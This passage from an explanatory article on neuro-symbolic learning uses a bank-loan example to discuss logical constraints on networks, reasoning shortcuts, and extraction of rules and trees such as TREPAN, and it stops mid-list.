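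A stricter teacher doesn't remove the conflict with the files. If $c$ is so large that the teacher never approves a defaulter, a student that gives equal weight to the teacher and the files still ends up at 0.275. Semantic loss with $w=1$ gives the same result, because in this simple case the two training objectives differ only by a constant factor. A student that gives the teacher less than about 9% of the weight would still approve row 101.

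The developer can deploy either the student or the teacher. The student contains no readable rule. The teacher applies the rule as a separate step at every prediction, which takes extra computation but lets anyone read the rule and see what it changed. With a finite $c$, even the teacher can break the rule.

### Blocking forbidden outputs

To rule out violations altogether, the system has to control what comes out of the network. One way is to add a final layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of exactly zero. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use a design called a semantic probabilistic layer, which computes

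$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(y)}{Z_x},\qquad Z_x=\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)\,c(y).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution the network would produce without the rule, and $c(y)$ is zero for every output that breaks the rule. Dividing by $Z_x$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

In row 101, the hard layer sets approval to zero and leaves refusal at 0.45. If $c$ is 1 for permitted outputs, $Z_x$ is 0.45, and the probability of refusal becomes 0.45/0.45 = 1. The semantic loss used the same total, since it is minus the logarithm of $Z_x$. A soft constraint trains the network to make this total larger, while a hard layer removes all probability from forbidden outputs.

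A hard layer is only as reliable as the symbols it works with. Suppose "past default" has a probability of 0.8 based on the credit report, and the rule covers both outputs. The layer removes the combination of default and approval, which had a probability of 0.44, and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.56. Approval drops from 0.55 to 0.20, but the probability of a past default also drops, from 0.80 to 0.64, without any new evidence from the credit report. If the system wrongly concludes that there was no default, it can lend to a defaulter without breaking the rule as stated.

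The developer can also get the formula wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues had language models translate written descriptions of constraints into formulas, and then built layers from those formulas. On a street-scene labelling task, one model given a less detailed description produced a formula so wrong that none of the system's test outputs satisfied the correct constraint. Formulas that were merely too permissive did much less harm, probably because the network learned from the data to avoid most of the invalid outputs.

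A program that checks the network's output from outside can have the same effect as a layer. The bank's filter that refuses everyone with a past default is a simple example. Such a program, often called a shield, compares a proposed output or action with a formal rule and then accepts, changes or rejects it. Marra and colleagues add that a shield can operate during training, where it can stop a system that learns by trial and error from trying something dangerous. They stress that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

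In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system learns by trial and error while a symbolic component blocks the actions it classifies as impermissible. This component also has to be trained. The system breaks the constraints more often at the start, when the component may still misclassify actions, but the violation rate quickly falls to near zero as training goes on.

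A layer or a shield keeps the rule in the deployed system, where the bank can read it. The bank can also record each case in which the rule overrode the network. For the original loan network, those cases would be the 2% of applicants in row 101. Marra and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful to the symbolic calculation, but add that they don't explain how the network arrived at the symbols or probabilities it passed to that calculation.

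### How often networks break soft constraints

Experiments by Xu and colleagues already showed that a penalty can help a great deal and still leave many violations. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections removed at random. They used 1,600 examples, a fifth of them for testing. Semantic loss raised the share of test answers that were valid paths from 6.99% to 69.89%. In another, the network had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, using data from 5,000 people. The share of valid rankings rose from 2.72% to 55.28%.

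In both cases the network got slightly fewer individual yes/no outputs right, for example 83.14% instead of 85.91% on the grids. But it got the complete path right far more often, 28.51% of the time instead of 5.62%. A path with one wrong connection may have nearly all its individual outputs correct and still not reach its destination.

Bortolotti and colleagues report newer results on 18 tasks, with five training runs for each setting. They compared a network without constraints, the same network with semantic loss at weight 1, and one with a hard layer. The table below shows five of the tasks. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

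| Task | Constraint satisfied, no rule | Constraint satisfied, semantic loss | F1, no rule | F1, semantic loss | F1, hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (road-r) | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Paths on game maps (warcraft) | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Image categories (cifar100) | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

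The hard layer satisfied the constraint on every output. With semantic loss, the network violated it on more than a tenth of the test inputs in seven of the 18 tasks. In several of the other tasks, networks without any rule already satisfied the constraint at least 98% of the time, so the penalty could improve little.

On Sudoku, F1 alone can be misleading. Semantic loss had the highest F1 of the three (although the results vary a lot between runs), but 77% of its answers broke the rules of the puzzle.

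Bortolotti and colleagues kept the penalty weight at 1 throughout, and a larger weight might have reduced these violations. The figures therefore show how semantic loss performs at a common setting rather than the best it can do.

Test data also usually resemble the training data, and violations can become much more common when they don't. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, collect results for Sudoku solvers that learn to satisfy the constraints and have no symbolic check at the end. One of them, SATNet, solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, as in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in. The best purely neural solver they discuss failed on about 10.5% of these harder puzzles, even after generating 4,096 candidate answers for each.

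These figures are only indirect evidence about semantic loss or fuzzy logic, because they come from earlier papers whose solvers didn't use the penalties described above. But the rules of Sudoku are the same in easy and hard puzzles, so a network that had learned the rules, and not just patterns that fit its training puzzles, shouldn't have collapsed like this.

A network can also learn a rule from examples, so a low violation rate doesn't show that anybody gave it the rule. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes experiments on artificial tasks with yes/no outputs and a logical constraint on them. An ordinary network that predicted each output separately broke the constraint in about 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the task. A network that predicted the outputs one after another, taking its earlier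 answers into account, broke it in at most 1.1% of cases, and never on the tasks with the tightest constraints. Neither network was given the constraint, and the second learned it from examples, all of which satisfied it.

### What hard constraints cost

A hard constraint doesn't have to reduce accuracy. On the 18 tasks of Bortolotti and colleagues, the hard layer had a higher F1 than the unconstrained network on eight, a lower one on three and the same to two decimals on seven. The largest loss was on cifar100, where F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.35 and the share of positive predictions that were right fell from 0.66 to 0.32. Not all of these differences are due to the constraint, because the layer also changes the design of the last part of the network.

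Buleshnyi and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a rule on yes/no outputs. The first leaves the trained network unchanged and, when its output breaks the rule, uses a solver to find the permitted output that changes the fewest answers. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points over the ordinary network across the three harder levels of constraint they tested. The second adds a layer called CCN+, which corrects outputs both during and after training. On the same tasks, its effect ranged from a gain of 1.0 points to a loss of 1.6. The standard errors were around one point, so these effects are hard to distinguish from zero.

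The solver succeeded because every correct answer in these data satisfied the constraint. Any output that broke it was therefore certainly wrong, and changing that output couldn't make matters worse. The gain shrank from 6.1 points with 400 training examples to 1.7 with 16,000.

The loan bank's case differs because its own files contain exceptions to its rule. If its officers keep deciding as they have in the past, the network's approval in row 101 will match 55% of their decisions there, while an enforced refusal would match only 45%. Since 2% of applicants fall in that row, enforcing the rule would lower overall agreement with the officers by 0.2 percentage points. Whether that is a loss of accuracy depends on whether the bank thinks its officers were right to make exceptions.

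Computation is a more consistent problem. Semantic loss and the hard layer both rely on a sum that belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Compiling the formula into a circuit helps only if the circuit stays small, and Marra and colleagues warn that its size can grow exponentially. In the experiments of Buleshnyi and colleagues, a layer for numerical rather than yes/no outputs needed a slow compilation step, which ran out of time on the two more complex levels of constraint. The solver that repaired outputs one by one worked at every level.

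A soft constraint adds computing time only during training, and the added time can be small. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026), which uses logical penalties to train a system that marks out objects in images, found that training with most single constraints took about as long as ordinary training. Applying all of them together took 0.64 seconds per training step, the longest time it recorded.

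A hard constraint must be applied again for every output. *ChopChop* (2025) measured how long this takes for language models that write computer code, where a program checks each token (a word or piece of a word) before accepting it. The program checks whether the text so far can still become code that meets the requirements. This added between tens of milliseconds and a couple of hundred milliseconds per token, which *ChopChop* describes as very little for the assurance it provides. One of the models, with 13 billion parameters, took 81 milliseconds to produce a token without any check, so at the upper end of that range, checking a token takes longer than producing it. Most of the checking time is spent confirming tokens that were already acceptable. When the models wrote TypeScript, a common programming language, 96.4% of the tokens passed on the first try.

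## What does a network trained under logical rules explain?

Once the bank enforces its rule, it can promise applicants that nobody with a past default will get a loan and report each case where the rule overrode the network. This is the best reason to call such systems explainable by design, as Calegari and colleagues do.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) reports a common belief that a network's compliance with the rules makes it easier to understand what the network has learned. Marra and colleagues similarly claim that neuro-symbolic models are typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning isn't too complex and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meaning to their symbols. People can then trace a decision back to the symbols behind it and correct any that are wrong. Most of the problems arise from the second condition, that both parts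 share the same meanings.

Even with shared meaning, one rule explains little, because 16 of the 256 possible policies satisfy the bank's rule. Adding inputs doesn't help, since the rule always fixes the output in half of the rows. With a fourth yes/no input, 256 of the 65,536 possible policies would satisfy it.

Adding rules reduces the number of policies the network could follow. In the previous section, the bank also refused anyone with high debt and no steady income, which leaves eight policies. If another rule requires it to approve everyone else, only one is left. An auditor then knows every decision in advance, but she still doesn't know how the network arrives at them.

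### Agreeing with a rule and using it

A network can agree with a rule without using it. With the rule enforced, the loan network refuses all defaulters. If the default were removed, applicants in rows 101, 111 and 001 would get the loan. Those in row 011 (no steady income, high debt, past default) would still be refused, because the network also refuses row 010. The default therefore made no difference to the decision for the third of defaulters who are in row 011.

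The problem is worse if the bank checks agreement only on old files. Suppose every old file with a default also contains a letter from a debt collector. A network that refuses everyone with such a letter, and ignores the default itself, will satisfy the rule on all the old files. The penalty for breaking the rule would be zero, so training would not correct the network. It may then approve a loan for a defaulter whose file has no such letter.

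If the three yes/no facts are the network's only inputs, the auditor could find out by trying all eight combinations. A policy that ignores past defaults and still never approves a defaulter has to refuse everyone. But this test assumes the network receives the facts directly. In many neuro-symbolic systems, the network has to infer them from images or text, so the rule constrains only what the network classifies as a default.

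### How symbols lose their meaning

Suppose that instead of the bank typing in the three facts, a network reads each scanned application file and outputs them. A fixed program then applies the bank's rules. The program refuses anyone who has a past default, or who has both high debt and no steady income, and approves everybody else. The bank trains the network on files labeled with the correct decision but not with the facts, because labeling those would take a clerk's time on every file.

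This network can make every decision correctly while getting many facts about the applicants wrong. For example, it might output "steady income" for everyone without high debt, and "high debt" for everyone without a steady income. An applicant who has both then comes out as having neither, and one who has neither comes out as having both. The bank approves both types of applicant if they have no default and refuses both if they have one, so no decision changes. But two of the three symbols are wrong for the 31% of applicants in rows 110, 000, 111 and 001. An approved applicant in row 110 who asks for the reason would hear that she has no high debt, which is false.

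This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define one as a set of learned concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. They also show how to count them. Let $g$ be the true facts in a file, $\alpha(g)$ the facts the network outputs, and $\beta$ the program that turns facts into a decision. The network fits the data perfectly if $\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)$ for every combination of facts that occurs in the data. The intended solution is $\alpha(g)=g$, and every other mapping that passes is a shortcut, so their number is

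$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the data}\big\}-1.$$

The sum runs over all mappings the network can learn. The formula assumes that the true facts can be read from each file and that they determine the decision. It also counts only networks whose outputs carry no uncertainty. If there are two such solutions, there are infinitely many mixtures of them.

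If the network can learn any mapping and all combinations occur in the data, it can read each combination as any combination that leads to the same decision. There are then $n_y^{\,n_y}$ ways to read the $n_y$ combinations that lead to decision $y$, and the total number of readings is the product over all decisions. Under the bank's rules, three combinations lead to approval and five to refusal, which gives $3^3\times5^5=84{,}375$ readings, all but one of them shortcuts.

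The original network's policy, with four approvals and four refusals, would allow $4^4\times4^4=65{,}536$. So the change made the bank's behaviour easier to state but left the symbols slightly less determined, because more combinations now lead to the same decision.

Labels on the decisions fully determine what the symbols mean only if each decision follows from a single combination of facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the subject, compares two tasks with the same two yes/no concepts. In one, the label is twice the first concept plus the second, so the four combinations have four different labels and no shortcut exists. In the other, the label is "first or second", so three combinations share a label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in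 the rules. If two symbols can be swapped without violating any constraint, the data can't determine which is which.

For larger tasks, the 2024 benchmark rsbench includes a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. A high count means that the training data don't determine what the symbols mean. Training may still reach the intended solution, which fits the data as well as the shortcuts do.

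### All zeros

Marra and colleagues give an extreme example with handwritten digits. The network receives three unlabelled images, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must sum to the third. A network that outputs 0 for every image satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0.

If the network reads each image separately and the data include every sum up to 9, this is the only shortcut. Let $\alpha(n)$ be the digit the network outputs when it sees an $n$. The example 0 + 0 = 0 forces $\alpha(0)=2\alpha(0)$, so $\alpha(0)=0$. Since 1 + 1 = 2, $\alpha(2)=2\alpha(1)$, and continuing in this way gives $\alpha(9)=9\alpha(1)$. No digit is larger than 9, so $\alpha(1)$ is 0 or 1. If $\alpha(1)=1$, the network reads every digit correctly, and if $\alpha(1)=0$, it reads every digit as 0. A single labelled image of a 1 would rule out the all-zero solution, but the rule can't, even with unlimited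 data.

The usual version of the task is easier because the network learns from pairs of images with their correct sum. The network can still go wrong if there are few pairs. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a training set with only two pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so there are 60 ways to read the four images, and 59 of them are shortcuts. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes all the shortcuts. The first leaves only one way to read the 5, and therefore the 4. The second then does the same for the 3, and therefore the 2.

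### Pedestrians and red lights

The second standard example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network takes the camera image as input and outputs the two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a rule turns them into "stop" or "go". Three of the four combinations mean stop, so by the formula above there are 27 readings, 26 of them shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two symbols. Another outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never outputs "pedestrian".

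The car with this second shortcut stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is a red light that isn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be worthless, because it would apply only to the symbol for pedestrians.

Engineers might then reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that the ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. The network would classify people on the road as a red light, and the ambulance would drive on. Both the old and new rules are correct, and the system applies them without error.

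None of this affects safety for a car that will only ever use the original rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* makes the general point that shortcuts do no harm if all one wants is accurate decisions that comply with the rules. But they damage explanations and any later use of the symbols.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato and colleagues tested how often shortcuts occur in practice with three systems. DeepProbLog passes the network's symbols to a logic program, while semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise violations of the rules during training. In the first experiment, the systems learned to add two handwritten digits from data that included all 100 pairs, and a single network read both images together. The formula allows about $5\times10^{78}$ readings. For each system, they trained networks until 30 had almost perfect likelihood on the training data,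 then checked the digits those networks predicted. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

When a network read each image separately, the share dropped to zero in all three, because each pair of identical digits has a different sum, so the sum determines the digit. This protection weakens if the answers are only nearly right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* cites a bound under which the digit error can be on the order of the square root of the sum error, so, up to a constant factor, a network that gets 1% of sums wrong could get 10% of digits wrong.

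Reading images separately is also not enough if the training data are incomplete. Every network in the next two experiments read the images separately, but was trained on only some of the digit pairs. One task used 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The other used three sums, 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. A third experiment used real driving scenes, with 21 yes/no concepts and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

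| Task | System | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even or odd pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Three sums | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three sums | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Three sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

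The digit scores are close to zero, below the one in ten or so that random guessing would get right, because the sums make the reading of one digit determine the readings of others. In the first task, the even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Once the network assigns a value to the 6, the sums fix the other four even digits. Any value from 1 to 6 satisfies the sums, and every wrong value makes the other four digits wrong too. If the network reads a 6 as a 5, for example, it has to read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5 and 8 as 7. The odd digits also have six solutions, which makes 36 combinations in total. Marconato and colleagues give 7 × 7 = 49, but the sums they list allow only 36. The three sums have just one shortcut, which also gets every digit wrong.

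These tasks are artificial, and the experimenters chose the pairs so that shortcuts would exist. The driving data are more realistic. If they contained every combination of concepts, the number of readings that give the right answer for "move forward" and "stop" alone would be $7^7\times280^{280}$, which has 692 digits. Shortcuts account for only part of the gap between DeepProbLog's score of 39.4 and 100. Systems trained with labels for all 21 concepts reached only about 60 to 62, partly because the labels for turning left were poor, so a fairer estimate is that DeepProbLog lost about 20 points by learning from actions alone.

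### Remedies

A developer can make shortcuts less likely by changing the rules, the data, the training objective or the network. The counting formula gives the effect of each change for the bank's scanned files. The table assumes that all eight rows occur in the data, and its figures include the intended reading.

| What the bank does | Readings that fit every decision |
|---|---|
| Trains on decisions only | 84,375 |
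| Labels the facts in files from row 110 | 28,125 |
| Trains the network on mortgage decisions as well | 12,500 |
| Requires it to read different rows differently | 720 |
| Reads each fact from its own page with its own network | 1 |

#### Labels for the concepts

Labeling the facts in row 110 determines how the network reads that row, but not the others. To rule out every shortcut with labels alone, a clerk would have to label examples from all eight rows, and each additional fact would double the number of rows. Labels are more useful if the network can apply what it learns from one combination to others, for instance by reading each fact separately.

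In the experiment with even and odd pairs, Marconato and colleagues labelled the digits 4 and 9. These two labels were almost never enough in practice, although in theory the 4 fixes all the even digits and the 9 all the odd ones.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward for using all digits equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
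| Rebuilding the image from the symbols | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The scores are again F1 for the digits. The theory describes networks that fit the data and the labels as well as possible, and gradient descent can presumably get stuck before it reaches that point. So even if a task has no shortcuts in theory, training on it can still produce a network with the wrong symbols. Semantic loss did worst in the last two rows, probably because it uses a separate neural layer to produce the answer, and that layer can make up for wrong digits.

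In the driving experiment, full concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by action score would therefore get the one with worse explanations.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also describes a version that needs fewer labels, in which the network compares each input with a few labelled examples of each concept. This can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labels do, provided the inputs for each concept form a separate cluster inside the network.

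#### More tasks and more rules

The bank could train the same network on a second decision that uses the same facts, such as giving mortgages to anyone with a steady income and no default. The network that confused income with debt would now fail, because it would refuse a mortgage to everyone in row 110. But 12,500 readings would still fit both decisions, mainly because the bank refuses a mortgage in all five rows where it refuses a loan.

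How much a second task helps depends on the task. In the experiment with three sums, Marconato and colleagues also trained the networks on the products. The concept scores rose from 0.0 to 99.8 for DeepProbLog and semantic loss, and to 98.3 for Logic Tensor Networks. Training on the products alone gave scores between 37.6 and 78.1, because 0 × 2 is 0 whichever digit the network classifies the 2 as.

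The same remedy is weaker on the example with two pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. Sums and products together leave four of the 60 readings, because the digits in each pair can be swapped without changing either result. For example, a network that reads the 4 as a 5 and the 5 as a 4 still gets 9 and 20. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states, not quite correctly, that only the intended reading remains.

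Developers can also add a rule that breaks a symmetry. In the driving example, they could state that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that outputs "red light" for a pedestrian would violate this rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. Developers can't do this for addition, because changing the rule would change the task.

#### Networks that report their uncertainty

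If nothing settles what a symbol means, the network's output could at least show that uncertainty. One way is to train several networks that all make the right decisions and compare their symbols. Suppose half of the bank's networks read the facts correctly and half confuse income with debt. On average they give "steady income" a probability of 0.5 in rows 110, 000, 111 and 001, and they agree everywhere else. The bank then knows that its networks read past default consistently, but that it should ask a clerk about income and debt in those files. Two methods, bears (2024) and NeSyDM (2026), rely on this kind of measure.

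A single network often can't express such doubt, because many systems predict each symbol independently. If such a system gives "steady income" and "high debt" a probability of 0.5 each for an applicant in row 110, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to high debt without steady income, which leads to a refusal. The probability of approval falls from 1 to 0.75, which training penalises. The network therefore does better by committing to one reading, even a wrong one.

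Agreement between several networks isn't proof either, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. For example, digit networks that all output 0 for every image would agree perfectly.

### Does training under rules make a network easier to explain?

A direct test would train the same network with and without the rules, then compare how well people or a simpler model can account for its decisions. None of the experiments above does this. They measure whether the answers and symbols are right, and the experiments on soft and hard constraints in the previous section measured accuracy and violations. Zhang and Sheng's readability grades don't test this either. The systems with their lowest grade include one from 2023 that reasons with explicit rules about colours, shapes and digits. It got that grade because the neural network that supplies those concepts remains unreadable.

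The driving experiment of Marconato and colleagues compared two versions of a network that learned 21 concepts from labels. In one, the network learned from the labels alone, and the system applied the rules only afterwards. In the other, the network also learned from the correct actions through the rules. Training through the rules raised the score for actions from 64.8 to 68.2. The score for concepts went from 60.3 to 60.5, while a rival system with concept labels but no rules scored 62.1.

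## How is a trained network simplified into rules or a tree?

The loan network approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: a steady income, no high debt and no past default. This rule gives the same answer as the network in all eight rows, and anyone can apply it without a computer. The rule is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network.

With three yes/no inputs, a person can find the rule by looking at the table, but larger networks need a method. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It runs inputs through the network, records the outputs, and fits rules or a tree to them. A decompositional method reads the network's weights and translates its units into rules one at a time. Calegari and colleagues class three of the methods in their survey as pedagogical and seven as decompositional. They list three more separately because these produce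 trees. One of these, TREPAN, works only by querying the network, like the pedagogical methods.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. If $f(x)$ is the network's decision on input $x$, $s(x)$ is the surrogate's decision and $P(x)$ is the share of inputs equal to $x$, then

$$\text{fidelity}(s,f)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x)=f(x)\}.$$

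The rule "at least two of the three conditions" has a fidelity of 100%. Rules of this form are called M-of-N rules, because they hold when at least M of N conditions do. They can be much shorter than equivalent rules that use only "and" and "or". Written that way, the loan rule becomes three rules, one for each pair of conditions, and "at least five of ten" becomes 252.

A shorter surrogate approves applicants with a steady income and no past default, and refuses all others. It disagrees with the network in rows 000 and 101. If all eight rows count equally, its fidelity is 75%. But only 5% of the bank's applicants fall in those two rows, so its fidelity on actual applicants is 95%, the highest that any tree with two tests can reach. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of inputs used to compute it.

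Dropping one condition is a greater loss than one would expect from the 5% figure, because the shorter surrogate does not show that the network breaks the bank's rule against lending to defaulters, which happens only in row 101.

Accuracy measures how often a model gives the correct answer, while fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the network, whether or not the network is correct. Suppose that in each row the bank's loan officers approved the same share of applicants as the network gives as its output. The network then matches just under 85% of their decisions, and the two-test tree matches 0.8 percentage points fewer. The tree changes 5% of the network's decisions but loses little accuracy, because the officers were almost evenly divided about the applicants in the two rows where the tree and the network differ.

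The third measure is size, which researchers usually take to be the number of tests in a tree or conditions in a set of rules. They use it as a stand-in for how easy the surrogate is to understand, which is harder to measure.

### Querying the network

In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. In the mid-1990s, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) introduced TREPAN, which grows such a tree from a network's outputs. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the method more fully.

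1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and replaces their original labels with the network's decisions. The loan officers approved only 55% of applicants in row 101, but every example from that row now gets the label "approve".
2. If too few examples reach a node, TREPAN generates more and uses the network to label them. It draws a value for each input at random, following that input's distribution in the training data, and makes sure that the new example passes all the tests on the way to the node.
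3. At each node, it looks for the test that best separates the decisions. It starts with the best single condition and then adds others to form an M-of-N test. Each time, it either leaves M unchanged or raises it by one.
4. It expands the node where a further test could improve fidelity most. To find this node, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach a node by the share of those inputs on which the tree is wrong about the network.
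5. It stops at a node if nearly all inputs there seem to get the same decision, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit. Finally, it merges branches whose leaves all give the same prediction.

In an ordinary tree learner, each test divides the data, so lower nodes rely on fewer examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating as many examples as it needs in step 2 and querying the network for their labels. In the original experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

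To compare tests, Craven uses information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the decision. Before any test, the uncertainty about a loan decision is 0.81 bits, assuming that the training examples have the same proportions as the bank's applicants. A test for steady income removes 0.45 bits, one for past default 0.23 and one for high debt 0.19, so TREPAN starts with steady income. If it adds "no past default" and requires both conditions, the gain rises to 0.62 bits. If it then adds "no high debt" but still requires two conditions, the gain is the full 0.81 bits. The first node then contains the whole M-of-N rule, and the tree needs no other nodes to test applicants.

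If each test could contain only one condition, the tree would grow more slowly. The test for steady income produces two leaves. The tree approves everyone at the "yes" leaf and refuses everyone at the "no" leaf. Of all applicants, 4% are at the "yes" leaf but refused by the network, and 3% are at the "no" leaf but approved by it. Step 4 therefore expands the "yes" leaf first. The best test there is past default, and adding it gives the two-test tree. The table shows what happens if growth continues.

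| Number of tests | Applicants the tree approves | Rows that agree with the network | Fidelity on applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone | 4 of 8 | 75% |
| 1 | those with a steady income | 6 of 8 | 93% |
| 2 | those with a steady income and no past default | 6 of 8 | 95% |
| 3 | the same | 6 of 8 | 95% |
| 4 | row 000 as well | 7 of 8 | 98% |
| 5 | row 101 as well | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The third test changes no decisions by itself. If growth stopped there, the final merging step would remove it.

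A different tree reaches 98% with only three tests. It refuses anyone with a past default and anyone with both high debt and no steady income, and it approves everyone else. The bank built these same two rules into its KBANN network, and they differ from the loan network's decisions only in row 101. A method that picks one test at a time misses this tree because the tree has to start with past default, which is not the best single test.

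TREPAN's generated examples may also be unrealistic, because it draws each input separately. Among the bank's applicants, 76% have a steady income, 41% have high debt and 15% have a past default. Drawing these inputs separately would put 12% of generated applicants in row 000 and 6.7% in row 101, compared with 3% and 2% of real applicants. On the generated applicants, the two-test tree has a fidelity of only 81%.

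Craven partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes if a statistical test shows that they have changed. At the node for people with a steady income, the new estimate would put 4.1% of all applicants in row 101, which is closer to the real figure but still twice as high.

TREPAN also decides statistically when to stop at a node. It makes the node a leaf only if there are enough examples there and they all have the same decision. The required number is $z^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and $z$ depends on how certain the user wants to be. For 5% exceptions and 95% certainty, this is about 52 examples.

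### TREPAN's original results

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The largest of their four data sets had 20,000 examples and 64 inputs. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the original labels.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
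|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. So a tree learned from a good network can be more accurate than one learned directly from the network's training data.

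Comparing trees by their number of tests makes TREPAN's trees look smaller than they are, because one of its tests can contain many conditions. Measured by conditions instead, TREPAN's trees were about twice as large as C4.5's on the promoter data (23.8 against 11.2) and slightly larger on heart disease and votes. They were much smaller only on protein-coding DNA, with 36 conditions against 155.

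The promoter results also show how fidelity and accuracy can differ. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one model was right each time. Since the network was 3 points more accurate, it must have been right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of the test examples, and the tree right and the network wrong on about 5.7%. Those 5.7% are an advantage for someone who only wants good predictions, but errors for someone who wants the tree to show how the network behaves.

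TREPAN makes no assumptions about the network's structure or training, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work on other opaque models too.

### Reading the weights

For a decompositional example, suppose a small network with two hidden units, A and B, makes the same eight decisions as the loan network. Both units use the logistic function, so their activations lie between 0 and 1.

| Unit | Steady income | High debt | Past default | Bias |
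|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 0.2 | −3 | −3 | 1.5 |

In the output unit, A and B each have a weight of 4, and the bias is −2. The network approves the loan if that unit's sum is positive.

Many decompositional methods begin by treating each unit as either on or off. Here, a unit counts as on when its sum is positive. The method then looks for the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee the unit is on, whatever the other inputs are.

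In unit A, steady income and the bias add up to 3. High debt or a past default alone lowers the sum to 1, and both together lower it to −1. Without a steady income, the sum is never positive. So A is on for applicants who have a steady income and do not have both high debt and a past default. B's sum is at least 1.5 for applicants with neither high debt nor a past default, and at most −1.3 for everyone else. The steady income weight never affects whether B is on, so the method can remove it. The output unit approves the loan if either A or B is on.

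Joining the layers means replacing A and B with their conditions. This gives three rules, each of which is enough for approval:

- steady income and no high debt
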